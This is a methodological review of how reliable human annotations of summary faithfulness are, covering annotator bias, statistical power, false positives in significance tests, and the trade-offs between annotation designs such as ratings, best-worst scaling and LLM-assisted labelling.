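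- In 38%, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the statement had a full name.
- In 30%, the wording was vague or had several meanings.
- In 20%, the verdict depended on background knowledge, such as knowing that H₂O is water.
- In 10%, it depended on numerical precision, such as whether 1,000 is acceptable for 1,000.3.

A written rule could settle most of the cases about background knowledge and numbers. The percentages do not describe the original datasets, because the team had already filtered out many unclear statements and did not check every label by hand.

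Most of Seo and colleagues' corrections went in the opposite direction to averaging bias. In their sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of supported statements rose from 47 to 62, so the original labels had often been too strict. Zhang and colleagues audited only summaries already labelled faithful, so they could find only labels that were too lenient. Human labels evidently err in both directions, and neither study shows which error is more common.

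Annotators may also judge whether a claim is true when they should judge whether the document supports it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, explain why this confusion shifts labels in one direction. They studied 900 answers to general knowledge questions that came with short reference answers. Their faithfulness criterion is the strict rule, with the reference answers in place of a source document. Their factual correctness criterion rejects an answer only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false claim.

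The faithfulness and factual correctness criteria give the same result for a plain correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks. Such an answer passes for factual correctness but fails for faithfulness.

Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect by comparing several language models' labels with human labels for factual correctness. When GPT-5-mini judged 300 answers by one system for faithfulness, it flagged 70 that the human annotator had accepted and missed 3 that the annotator had rejected. When prompted to judge factual correctness instead, it flagged 15 accepted answers and missed 21 rejected ones. Most other models shifted in the same direction, though Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less.

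The effect is probably smaller for summaries, because an article contains far more of the relevant facts than a short reference answer does. Even so, systems that add many true details score higher when annotators judge whether those details are true, as the leading system did in the XSum study by Maynez and colleagues.

### Real ambiguity

Even careful annotators who follow the same rules would disagree about some sentences. One summary in VeriGray describes a factory as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the relocation, because the article gives no date for the move.

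The ambiguity can also lie in the document. Another article reported Turkey's claim that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and in a summary, this became Syrian airspace. The summary is either right or the opposite of the article's meaning, depending on what "its" refers to.

Real ambiguity probably explains only a minority of disagreements, and missed errors and unclear rules explain more. VeriGray's annotators marked fewer than 1% of sentences Ambiguous, although they could do so only if they noticed both readings. In the data from Seo and colleagues, wording was the main problem in about 47 of 1,749 statements, or 2.7%. Experts also seem able to resolve most of their disagreements. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, two experts disagreed on 24% of 222 examples at first and on 7% after discussion, while kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85. Some of that rise may come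 from one expert giving way to the other.

### Random error and shared bias

Researchers often respond to disagreement by collecting more labels and averaging them. This reduces random error, which varies from one annotator to the next: one reader overlooks a wrong date, and another catches the date but misreads a name. It does not reduce shared bias, a tendency that most annotators have in common. In symbols, the score that annotator $k$ gives to system $i$'s summary of document $j$ is

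$$x_{ijk} = t_{ij} + b_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the correct score, $b_{ij}$ is the shared bias and $e_{ijk}$ is the annotator's random error. Averaging over $K$ independent annotators divides the variance of the random error by $K$ but leaves $b_{ij}$ as it was.

Missed errors contribute to both terms. A majority vote removes most misses when each annotator is likely to notice the error, as with the 80% accurate workers in the previous section. But when an error is so subtle that each annotator will probably miss it, extra votes make the wrong label more likely. If each has a 40% chance of noticing the error, a majority vote of three catches it 35% of the time and a majority vote of nine catches it 27% of the time.

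Averaging annotators' scores does not resolve unclear instructions. If annotators interpret the instructions differently, the average mixes their interpretations, and a team that recruits different people may get a different mix. If they all interpret the instructions the same way, they will agree with one another but not with a team that chose another interpretation. As more people judge an ambiguous sentence, the average approaches the share who read it one way, but that does not make the reading correct.

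Shared bias distorts a ranking when it benefits some systems more than others. Suppose system A makes errors in 20% of its summaries and annotators notice 80% of them, while system B makes errors in 30% but annotators notice only 40% because B's errors are subtler. The measured error rates will be 16% for A and 12% for B, so B will wrongly rank first. Adding annotators with the same bias will make this ranking more repeatable without correcting it.

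There is some evidence that systems differ in this way, although the numbers are small. In the main annotation round by Subbiah and colleagues, all three workers caught the error in four of the five ChatGPT summaries labelled unfaithful, but in only two of the nine GPT-4 summaries labelled unfaithful.

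## What happens to a ranking when there are few annotators?

With few annotators, a ranking depends heavily on who they are. Every annotator is a little harsher or more lenient than average, and may be more lenient towards one system than another. With only three annotators, these biases are unlikely to cancel out, even if each annotator judges a thousand summaries.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

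A system's average score would change if a team repeated its study with other documents and other annotators. To estimate by how much, split the score $x_{ijk}$ from the previous section into different parts:

$$x_{ijk} = \mu_i + d_{ij} + a_{ik} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average score that system $i$ would get over all the documents and annotators the team might have used. The term $d_{ij}$ is the effect of the document, since some articles are harder to summarise faithfully than others. The term $a_{ik}$ is the leaning of annotator $k$, the amount by which they tend to score system $i$ higher or lower than the average annotator does. The term $e_{ijk}$ is the random error, as before.

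Suppose the study has $M$ documents, $K$ annotators who share the work equally, and $R$ judgments of each summary. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are. The system's average contains $M$ document effects and $MR$ random errors, but only $K$ leanings, however many summaries each annotator reads. Its variance is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x_i) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{MR} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{K}$$

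More documents shrink the document and random-error terms, but only more annotators shrink the leaning term. In the invented example below, the standard deviations are 30 percentage points for documents, 30 for random error and 5 for leanings, and each summary gets one judgment:

| Documents | Annotators | Standard error of a system's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 30 | 4.3 points |
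| 1,000 | 3 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.6 points |

With 100 documents, adding annotators reduces the standard error only a little, because document differences and random error dominate. With 1,000 documents, adding annotators halves the standard error. With only three annotators, the standard error cannot fall below 2.9 points, however many documents they rate. Shared bias is part of $\mu_i$ in this model, so adding documents or annotators does not reduce it.

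### When annotators judge different systems

A ranking depends on the gaps between systems' scores, and some of the uncertainty in the scores can cancel out of those gaps. Each leaning has two components, the annotator's general harshness $h_k$ and a preference for or against the system, $g_{ik}$. If every annotator judges both systems equally often, harshness shifts both scores equally and cancels out of the gap. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show this for psychology experiments, where participants take the place of annotators. The leanings add $2\sigma_g^2/K$ to the variance of the gap when the same $K$ annotators judge both systems equally often, and $2(\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_g^2)/K$ when a separate group of $K$ annotators judges each system.

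Suppose two systems are equally faithful, but one annotator flags errors in 10% of summaries and another in 20%. If each annotator judges half of each system's summaries, both systems get an error rate of about 15%. If one annotator judges all of system A's summaries and the other all of system B's, A appears to be 10 points better. Judging more summaries with the same assignment would make this false difference look more certain.

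Studies rarely divide the work this badly on purpose, but random assignment can produce a milder version of the problem. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) simulated many small studies from professional translators' ratings of machine translations. It measured a method's stability by how often a repeat study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly. For English–German translation, stability was roughly twice as high when the same rater judged every system's version of a document as when translations were assigned to raters without restriction.

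Annotators' preferences for particular systems remain even when every annotator judges every output. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters compared consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists. All four preferred the AI system, but the average gap ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 rating points depending on the rater. The gap was large enough that removing any one rater did not change the order. Had the true gap been 0.2 points, differences of this size between raters could easily have reversed the order.

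Some evidence from summarisation is more reassuring. At the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), a series of evaluation campaigns for summarisation systems, a single assessor scored all systems' summaries on a given topic, so a harsh assessor did not put any one system at a disadvantage. Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, took the 2011 data and removed the topics scored by the one or two least consistent of seven assessors. The new system rankings had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the original. However, each new ranking reused most of the data behind the original, and with about 50 entries, many pairs were probably easy to order. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a fresh set of assessors would order the closest systems.

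### Three systems and 100 articles

Document differences and random error can make a ranking uncertain even before leanings come in. In the study by Falke and colleagues, 8% of summaries by a system called PGC were incorrect, compared with 25% for BUS and 26% for FAS. If each percentage comes from $n$ independent summaries, the 95% margin on the gap between two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

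With $n = 100$, the margin of error on the gap between PGC and FAS is about 10 points. The observed gap is 18 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28, and PGC is clearly better. BUS leads FAS by 1 point, with a margin of about 12. The data are therefore consistent with anything from an 11-point lead for FAS to a 13-point lead for BUS, and do not show which is more faithful. Confirming a real 1-point gap at these error rates would normally take about 30,000 summaries per system.

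Treating the samples as independent is a simplification, since the systems appear to have summarised the same articles. If both systems tend to fail on the same articles, the true margin of error is smaller. But even if FAS had failed on the same 25 articles as BUS and on one more, a single summary would determine their order.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that comparing summaries of shared articles can narrow the margin of error. Falke and colleagues used an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, to choose among alternative summaries that FAS had produced for each of the 100 articles. This replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one in 11 cases and did the opposite in 14, so the error rate rose from 26% to 29%. Calculated from these 25 changes, the margin of error on the 3-point rise is about 10 points, compared with about 12 for independent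 samples. That is still too wide to tell whether the entailment model made FAS better or worse.

### Telling accurate systems apart

Accurate systems are harder to rank because the gaps between them are small. Suppose one system is unfaithful in 6% of its summaries and another in 8%. If a team checks 100 summaries from each and labels them all correctly, it will find more unfaithful summaries from the better system about 24% of the time, and equal numbers from both about 9% of the time.

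Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives a study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They also set a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of summaries needed per system is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[m_1(1-m_1) + m_2(1-m_2)]}{(m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the error rates that the annotators would measure. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With perfect labels, the measured rates are the true ones, 0.06 and 0.08, and $n$ is about 2,550.

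Real annotators miss some errors and flag some faithful summaries. If they catch a share $s$ of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flag a share $f$ of faithful ones, a system with true error rate $p$ gets a measured rate of

$$m = sp + f(1-p)$$

If annotators catch 70% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flag 5% of faithful ones, the measured rates are 8.9% and 10.2%, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.3. The required sample grows to about 8,000 summaries per system, mainly because it is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Fewer summaries are needed if the systems summarise the same documents and tend to fail on the same ones.

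The figure of 8,000 assumes that all annotators have the same catch and false-alarm rates. Suppose instead that each annotator's preference for or against each system has a standard deviation of 1 point. With three annotators, the study would then have at most about 36% power, even with unlimited summaries. Reaching 80% would take at least ten annotators.

The ranking can also reverse if errors are harder to spot in the worse system's output, as the previous section showed for error rates of 20% and 30%. When both systems are accurate, a much smaller difference in detection is enough. If annotators catch 70% of the better system's unfaithful summaries but 50% of the other's, the measured error rates are 8.9% and 8.6%, so the worse system ranks higher. False alarms matter even more, because most summaries are faithful. If annotators catch 70% of unfaithful summaries from both systems, the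 order still reverses when they wrongly flag 5% of the better system's faithful summaries and 3.5% of the other's.

### False positives and low power

Annotators' leanings also undermine the usual statistical tests of whether a gap between systems is real, because those tests treat every judgment as independent. A hundred judgments by one annotator all reflect the same leaning, so they carry less information than a hundred judgments by different people.

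Steen and Markert measured the consequences using the coherence ratings from the first section and similar ratings of repetition. They fitted a statistical model that let annotators differ in harshness and in which systems they preferred. They then used the model to simulate studies in which all systems were equally good, with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. Any significant difference is therefore a false positive, which a test at the 5% level should produce in only 5% of studies.

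When three annotators judged everything, the tests gave false positives in about 40% of the artificial studies. This is the worst case, and it matches the eightfold inflation in the paper's abstract. By a simple calculation, it means that the true standard error of the gap was about 2.3 times as large as the tests assumed. With 60 annotators, the false-positive rate was roughly 8%, about 3 points too high.

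Researchers can avoid the problem with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between annotators and includes it in the uncertainty. They can instead average the judgments within separate groups of annotators and documents, and test the group averages. Neither method makes up for a lack of annotators. When Steen and Markert analysed their simulated data properly, power dropped sharply in studies with few annotators.

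Their survey of published evaluations suggests that many were at risk. Of 95 studies, 34 used a t-test or analysis of variance, common tests that treat judgments as independent, and 47 reported no significance test. Only 26 fully described how they divided the work among annotators, and in almost all of those, a few annotators judged every summary.

Larger datasets from other fields show a similar effect. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two AI models using human ratings of toxic comments. They either drew each comment's ratings separately or kept together the batches of 20 comments that the same people had rated. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and to 1,000 on others.

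None of these simulations used judgments of faithfulness, so the 40% false-positive rate does not carry over directly. Annotators may differ more in their tastes in coherence than in their views on whether an article supports a claim, but faithfulness annotators may also notice some systems' errors more readily than others'. The false-positive rate was also about 40% for repetition, where most summaries got the top score, as they often do for faithfulness. If faithfulness annotators differ in how they treat particular systems, tests that ignore this will still report too many differences between systems, and the problem will be worst with few annotators.

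### One judgment or several?

Most teams collect several judgments of each summary, which makes that summary's label more reliable but is usually an inefficient way to rank systems. Suppose a team has $K$ annotators and a budget of $n = MR$ judgments per system. However the team divides the judgments, the random-error term in the variance formula is $\sigma_e^2/n$ and the leaning term is $\sigma_a^2/K$. Only the document term, $\sigma_d^2/M$, depends on the division, and it is smallest when each summary gets one judgment and the study covers as many documents as possible.

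Steen and Markert found in their own data that, at equal cost, samples with one judgment per summary reproduced the full study's scores at least as well as samples with three, and usually better. The single-judgment samples also had more statistical power in simulations. For translation, Riley and colleagues found that rating $n$ documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

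Falke and colleagues collected nine judgments for each of 100 summaries per system. With the same number of judgments, they could have collected one for each of 900 summaries. Suppose that single workers catch 70% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flag 5% of faithful ones, while nine workers together make no mistakes. With single judgments, the measured gap between PGC and FAS would shrink from 18 points to about 12, but its margin of error would shrink from 10 points to about 3. The ranking would be more certain, but the measured error rates would be wrong, at 10% for PGC and 22% for FAS instead of 8% and 26%. A team that also needs accurate error rates, or reliable labels for single summaries, has good reason to collect several judgments per summary.

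In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the smallest budgets that gave significant results often used 50 or 100 ratings per item. These simulations tested how closely a model reproduced the human ratings of each item, which takes many ratings per item because it involves measuring how much people's opinions vary. They did not test which model had the higher average score.

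### How many crowd workers are enough?

Crowd workers are cheap enough to hire in large numbers, so several teams have tried to find out how many are enough. An early experiment shows why there may be no such number. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to score summaries on 44 topics by eight systems from the 2009 TAC campaign, which experts had already judged. Two workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 after reading two reference summaries. The evaluation cost $55.

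The workers' overall quality scores for the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. The workers judged different sets of summaries, just over five each, so differences in harshness did not cancel out. Their average scores ranged from 1.0 to 9.5, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Even if all 88 judgments of each system had come from different workers, a spread in harshness of that size would give the gap between two systems a standard error of about 0.35 points. No two adjacent systems in the crowd's ranking were that far apart. The true spread in harshness was probably smaller, since an average over five summaries is noisy.

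The paper also reports that differences between workers explained 44% of the variance in the crowd's scores, compared with 5% for differences between systems. The 44% probably overstates the effect of workers' leanings. The analysis had more than 100 workers and only 352 scores, so differences between workers would have explained roughly a third of the variance even if the scores had been random. But the systems' share is small in any case, which makes the systems hard to rank.

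The crowd's judgments were noisy, and the crowd also gave the highest overall score to a baseline that copies the opening sentences of the most recent article. The experts had ranked this baseline sixth of eight. Both groups rated it first for linguistic quality, so the workers seem to have confused good writing with good content. Gillick and Liu therefore doubted that extra judgments would bring the crowd's ranking close to the experts', and they did not say how many workers would be enough.

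*Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2020) reports a later study in which 24 crowd workers rated each of 50 German summaries of posts in a telephone company's customer forum. The study compared the workers' average ratings with those of two experts, who had discussed their disagreements. Three or fewer workers per summary were too few, and the benefit of adding workers levelled off at between five and eight, depending on the quality being rated.

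Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, then tested whether crowd results were repeatable. An earlier study had collected ratings of the 50 summaries from three workers per summary. They compared those ratings with the ratings from 100 random draws of three of the 24 workers, and the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.75. When they split the 24 workers into two groups of 12, the average correlation between the groups was 0.87 for overall quality and at least 0.79 for all but one of the other qualities. They recommended about ten or more workers per summary.

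The recommendations of five to eight and of ten or more are less different than they look, because reliability rises gradually. If two single workers' ratings correlate at $r$, the averages of two groups of $K$ workers should correlate at

$$r_K = \frac{Kr}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.87 between groups of 12 annotators implies a correlation $r$ of about 0.36 between individual annotators. The predicted correlation between groups rises gradually with their size, from 0.63 for groups of three to 0.74 for five, 0.82 for eight and 0.85 for ten.

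These correlations compare individual summaries that crowd workers wrote by copying sentences from the forum. There were no systems to rank, so the correlations don't show how many annotators a ranking needs. The team chose the 50 summaries to cover the full range from bad to good, which makes high correlations easier to reach. Most ratings concerned readability or usefulness, and none specifically measured faithfulness. For a ranking of systems, the total number of annotators matters more than the number per summary.

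*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech synthesis, compared rankings from samples of raters with the ranking from all raters to find how many were needed for a rank correlation of at least 0.95. It took about 200 raters for five systems but only about 100 for seven, probably mainly because the target is easier to meet with more systems. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems but only to 0.96 with seven, so the larger ranking can meet the target with two systems in the wrong order. Even with this many raters, the scores had wide confidence intervals, and the paper advises caution about small differences between neighbouring systems.

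## Which annotation designs make rankings more repeatable?

When systems perform similarly, asking annotators to pick the best and worst of several summaries can give a more repeatable ranking than asking them to rate each summary. Only one study of four systems found this, and the advantage disappeared on a second dataset, where one system was clearly worse than the others. Other designs raise agreement by training annotators, simplifying the question or giving them help from a language model. But studies of those designs mostly measured agreement on individual labels, which can rise without the labels becoming more accurate.

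### Ratings and best-worst scaling

Tang and colleagues compared crowdsourcing protocols on 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, each summarised by BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM. They divided each set of articles into 20 blocks of five. For each block, three Mechanical Turk workers judged all 20 summaries, and no worker could do more than two blocks in the whole study. Every worker therefore judged all four systems equally often, and each protocol used at least 30 workers per dataset.

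In the Likert version, workers rated the faithfulness of each summary from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). In best-worst scaling, they picked the most and least faithful of an article's four summaries, and had to choose even if several seemed equally good.

The team also tried a variant of each protocol. One extended the rating scale to ten points. The other was a weighted form of best-worst scaling, in which workers also scored the difference between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale. The table gives alpha and split-half reliability, both multiplied by 100:

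| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, 5 points | 4 | 46 | 22 | 93 |
| Best-worst scaling | 16 | 88 | 25 | 90 |
| Likert, 10 points | 13 | 51 | 30 | 95 |
| Weighted best-worst scaling | 29 | 92 | 31 | 93 |

Alpha never exceeds 31, yet split-half reliability is 88 or more in six of the eight cases. As with the coherence ratings in the first section, averaging can make system scores repeatable even when annotators disagree. Here, each system's score averages over 300 judgments. Tang and colleagues argue that system-level reliability matters more because the usual goal is to find the most faithful system.

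The choice of protocol made a large difference only on CNN/DailyMail. Workers gave most summaries there a 4 or a 5, and the team suggests that best-worst scaling helped by forcing workers to distinguish between these summaries. Differences in how harshly workers scored probably don't explain the gain in split-half reliability, since every worker judged every system.

However, a worker who finds no errors in any of the four summaries is still forced to choose, and has to do so on some other basis, such as fluency. If most workers prefer the same style, the scores will be repeatable without measuring faithfulness. The study did not compare the workers' choices with expert labels, so it can't rule this out. Best-worst scaling also gives only relative scores, which don't show how often a system makes errors.

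Steen and Markert found the opposite pattern for repetition, where most summaries also got the top rating. Their annotators either rated summaries on a seven-point scale or ranked all five summaries of a document without ties. Ranking was less reliable than rating for repetition (split-half reliability of 0.91 against 0.95) and slightly more reliable for coherence (0.98 against 0.96). Some annotators said the summaries were hard to rank because most avoided repetition well.

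The two studies' results may differ because the systems' average ratings were further apart in one than in the other. Average repetition ratings ranged from 4.88 to 6.14, which leaves little for a ranking protocol to improve. In the CNN/DailyMail study by Tang and colleagues, the four systems' average ratings were within 0.16 points of one another.

### How consistent were the workers?

Workers rating the same summary on a five-point scale disagreed in 88% of cases on CNN/DailyMail and 92% on XSum. With best-worst scaling, they disagreed in 75% and 70% of cases. The comparison favours best-worst scaling because it allows only three outcomes for a summary (best, worst or neither). Three workers choosing at random would disagree on about 84% of summaries with best-worst scaling, and on 96% with ratings spread evenly over five points.

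Workers were not very consistent with themselves either. Tang and colleagues asked 43 of them, without warning, to repeat a total of 860 annotations a week after finishing. On a five-point scale, their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points. Two random ratings from the whole study would differ by roughly 1.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.5 on XSum, so a worker's first rating predicted the second only modestly well.

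### What split-half reliability over four systems can show

The Likert ratings had a split-half reliability of 93 on XSum and 46 on CNN/DailyMail, but this does not mean that workers judged XSum summaries more carefully. Split-half reliability depends on how far apart the systems are as well as on how noisy the judgments are. If $S$ is the standard deviation of the systems' true scores and $E$ is the standard error of a system's score in one half of the data, the expected correlation between the halves is roughly

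$$\frac{S^2}{S^2 + E^2}$$

The standard deviation of the four average ratings was 0.074 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.29 on XSum. If these are close to the true values and $E$ was 0.08 on both datasets, the formula gives 0.46 and 0.93, the same as the published figures. So the wider spread of average ratings on XSum could account for the whole difference between the two figures.

Most of that spread comes from BERTSUM, which averaged 2.79 on XSum, while the other three systems scored between 3.29 and 3.43. Without BERTSUM, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 and the formula gives 0.44. BERTSUM reliably ranks last, but the ranking of the other three is probably no more reliable than the ranking of the systems on CNN/DailyMail.

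An invented example shows how high the correlation can be when the order changes:

| System | Average in first half | Average in second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| B | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| C | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| D | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The two halves put A, B and C in opposite orders, but their correlation is 0.91.

The real rankings also changed with the protocol. Five-point ratings, ten-point ratings and best-worst scaling all put BART first on both datasets, but on CNN/DailyMail, BERTSUM came third with five-point ratings, second with ten-point ratings and last with best-worst scaling. On XSum, PEGASUS ranked above ProphetNet with five-point ratings but below it with the other two protocols. Reporting how often each pair of systems keeps its order would be more informative than reporting a single correlation.

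### Labelling sentences by type of error

Another approach is to ask annotators smaller and more precise questions. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three Mechanical Turk workers check each of 4,942 sentences from 2,250 news summaries. Workers first decided whether the sentence was faithful. If it wasn't, they chose the type of error:

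- a wrong relation, such as "rejected" for "approved"
- a wrong person or thing
- a wrong circumstance, such as a date or place
- a pronoun or other reference with a wrong or missing antecedent
- a wrong link between statements, such as a false cause
- information from outside the article
- grammar too broken to make sense.

Judging one sentence at a time also leaves less room for the averaging bias that Zhang and colleagues suspect. Workers had to complete a tutorial and score at least 85% on a test before starting. During the main task, the team inserted sentences with artificial errors and blocked workers who judged fewer than half of them correctly.

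In the study by Pagnoni and colleagues, kappa was 0.58 between workers, and 0.86 between the workers' majority label and an expert's label on 201 sentences. Pagnoni and colleagues say the error types made the yes-or-no decision more objective, but majority voting is enough to explain the 0.86, as with the merged crowd labels of Falke and colleagues. If the sample were balanced and workers made mistakes independently, the majority label of three workers with a kappa of 0.58 between them would have a kappa of 0.92 with the truth.

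It is also hard to tell how much the error types contributed to the 0.58, since the workers were trained and tested too. The team says that rating whole summaries produced lower agreement in a pilot, but gives no figure. Workers agreed less on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39 on sentences that all three had marked unfaithful.

The detailed questions did not stop workers from overlooking errors. When two workers marked a reference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error in about 70% of cases. Often the summary used a suitable pronoun but never said who it referred to, and workers who had just read the article could fill in the name without noticing, even though the instructions described this problem.

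If workers missed many more reference errors, the true order of the three best CNN/DailyMail systems could easily differ from the recorded one. These three, out of five, had errors in 24% to 27% of their summaries, and reference errors made up 23% to 39% of the errors recorded for each.

### Making each label easier

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, designed a protocol in which an annotator reads each document once and then labels many versions of its summary. They used it to build a dataset called SummEdits:

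1. An annotator reads a document and a summary of it, and discards the summary if it is unfaithful or badly written.
2. A language model makes many small edits to the summary, such as changing "limited" to "abundant". The paper recommends about 30.
3. The same annotator labels each edited version consistent, inconsistent or borderline.

In the third step, the annotator has already checked the original summary and only has to decide whether an edit makes it unfaithful. Across ten types of document, from news stories to scenes from Shakespeare, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.82 with all three labels. It rose to 0.92 when the team removed every edited summary that any annotator had labelled borderline. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing doubtful cases also removes disagreements.

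SummEdits is useful for testing whether a metric can detect errors, but, as the paper acknowledges, it can't directly show which systems write faithful summaries. One model, GPT-3.5-turbo, made all the edits, so the errors are not those that different systems make when summarising. A ranking study also can't discard borderline cases as freely as SummEdits does. Some systems produce more of them than others, as the FaithBench results showed, and leaving them out would favour those systems.

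### Selecting workers

A research team can also choose its annotators more carefully without changing the task. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) started with 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates of at least 99%. The workers judged three summaries on six qualities, including faithfulness, and 62 failed an attention check. Only 26 made at most one mistake, and 12 of those then finished a longer task of rating 40 summaries.

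The team then tested these 12 workers on a new task. For 30 sets of four summaries, the workers rated how much of the information in each summary also appeared in a reference summary, and vice versa. Eight of the 12 finished, and their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection.

Selecting workers clearly improved agreement, but the team could not show that it improved accuracy. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the selected workers' scores and expert scores was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.65). That interval is too wide to show whether the workers were right. The task was also easier than checking a summary against a whole article, because it involved comparing two short texts.

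Filtering out workers after annotation has similar problems. When the team used MACE to remove less reliable workers from the group of 276, a strict threshold raised alpha to 0.75 but left only 18 of the 30 sets with any ratings, with an average of 1.2 workers each. MACE estimates reliability largely from how well a worker's answers agree with everyone else's, so it can remove a careful worker who notices errors that others miss.

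Selection also leaves fewer annotators, so their individual leanings are less likely to cancel out. Training may be better when suitable annotators are scarce. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checked facts against medical reviews, then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. Agreement rose by between about 0.11 and 0.17 in the second round, although kappa for this task was still only 0.52.

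### Comparing two texts at a time

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that annotators agree more on pairwise comparisons, the simplest form of ranking, than on ratings. The study used answers based on retrieved documents, and such answers resemble summaries of several sources. For each of 65 topics, workers compared three answers by people and three by GPT-4o. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven qualities, such as coherence and coverage.

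Alpha averaged 0.19 at first and 0.41 after the team used MACE to filter out roughly the least competent quarter of workers. Ratings of single answers on a four-point scale reached only 0.21 after the same filtering. The filtering tends to inflate alpha, but it did so for both methods. The comparison is rough because the ratings covered only 47 answers.

For about a fifth of the pairs, the workers reached no majority on most of the qualities. Three members of the research team judged 30 of these pairs, and their alpha averaged only 0.03. Annotators are likely to have the same difficulty with pairs of faithful summaries, which are common when systems are accurate.

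The study does not test pairwise judgments of faithfulness. The team left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources because judging them requires detailed comparison with those sources. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports a higher alpha of 0.78 for pairwise comparisons of summaries, but this figure combines several qualities. Its evaluators also had to reach a kappa above 0.70 on practice tasks before taking part.

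Comparing every pair of systems takes 6 judgments per document with four systems and 120 with sixteen, so Tang and colleagues left full pairwise comparison out of their study.

### Help from language models

The annotation tool in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* speeds up the search for evidence by automatically highlighting relevant passages. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) used a similar tool, which highlighted the quarter of source sentences most similar to each claim. In difficult cases, annotators could also consult at least three language models before deciding. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63.

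*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) gave annotators a debate in which one model wrote the case for a summary sentence being faithful, another wrote the case against, and a third assessed both. Agreement among the human annotators ranged from 0.46 for medical literature to 0.67 for news. These figures and the 0.63 don't show how much the models helped, because other studies used different documents and annotators.

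Helping annotators can raise their agreement in controlled comparisons, but the increase may be misleading. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators labelled quotes in subjective tasks. They agreed completely in 8% of cases without help and in 38% when the interface pre-highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels. The size of the increase suggests that many annotators simply accepted the suggestions.

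*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found a smaller effect in video labelling. Suggested labels raised consistency between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, but the match with a six-person consensus barely changed (0.63 without help, 0.64 with it). The consensus included each annotator's own labels, so it is only a rough check on accuracy.

Annotators may start to miss the same errors as the model, which may favour one system in the ranking. Their labels would then also unfairly favour any automatic metric based on a similar model.

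It is safer to have people label the summaries first and then use a model to look for mistakes. Laban and colleagues examined 101 summaries from an existing dataset that annotators had labelled faithful but GPT-4 had labelled unfaithful. For 80 of them, an annotator confirmed that GPT-4's explanation identified a real error. The check should also cover summaries labelled unfaithful, or it will miss faithful summaries that were labelled wrongly.

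### What the designs cost

The costs below are approximate and leave out the researchers' own time:

| Design | Cost | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings or best-worst scaling (Tang and colleagues) | $0.75 per summary | Three crowd workers |
| Sentence labels with error types (Pagnoni and colleagues) | $10 per summary | Three trained crowd workers |
| Edited summaries (Laban and colleagues) | $0.47 per edited version | Mostly one professional annotator |
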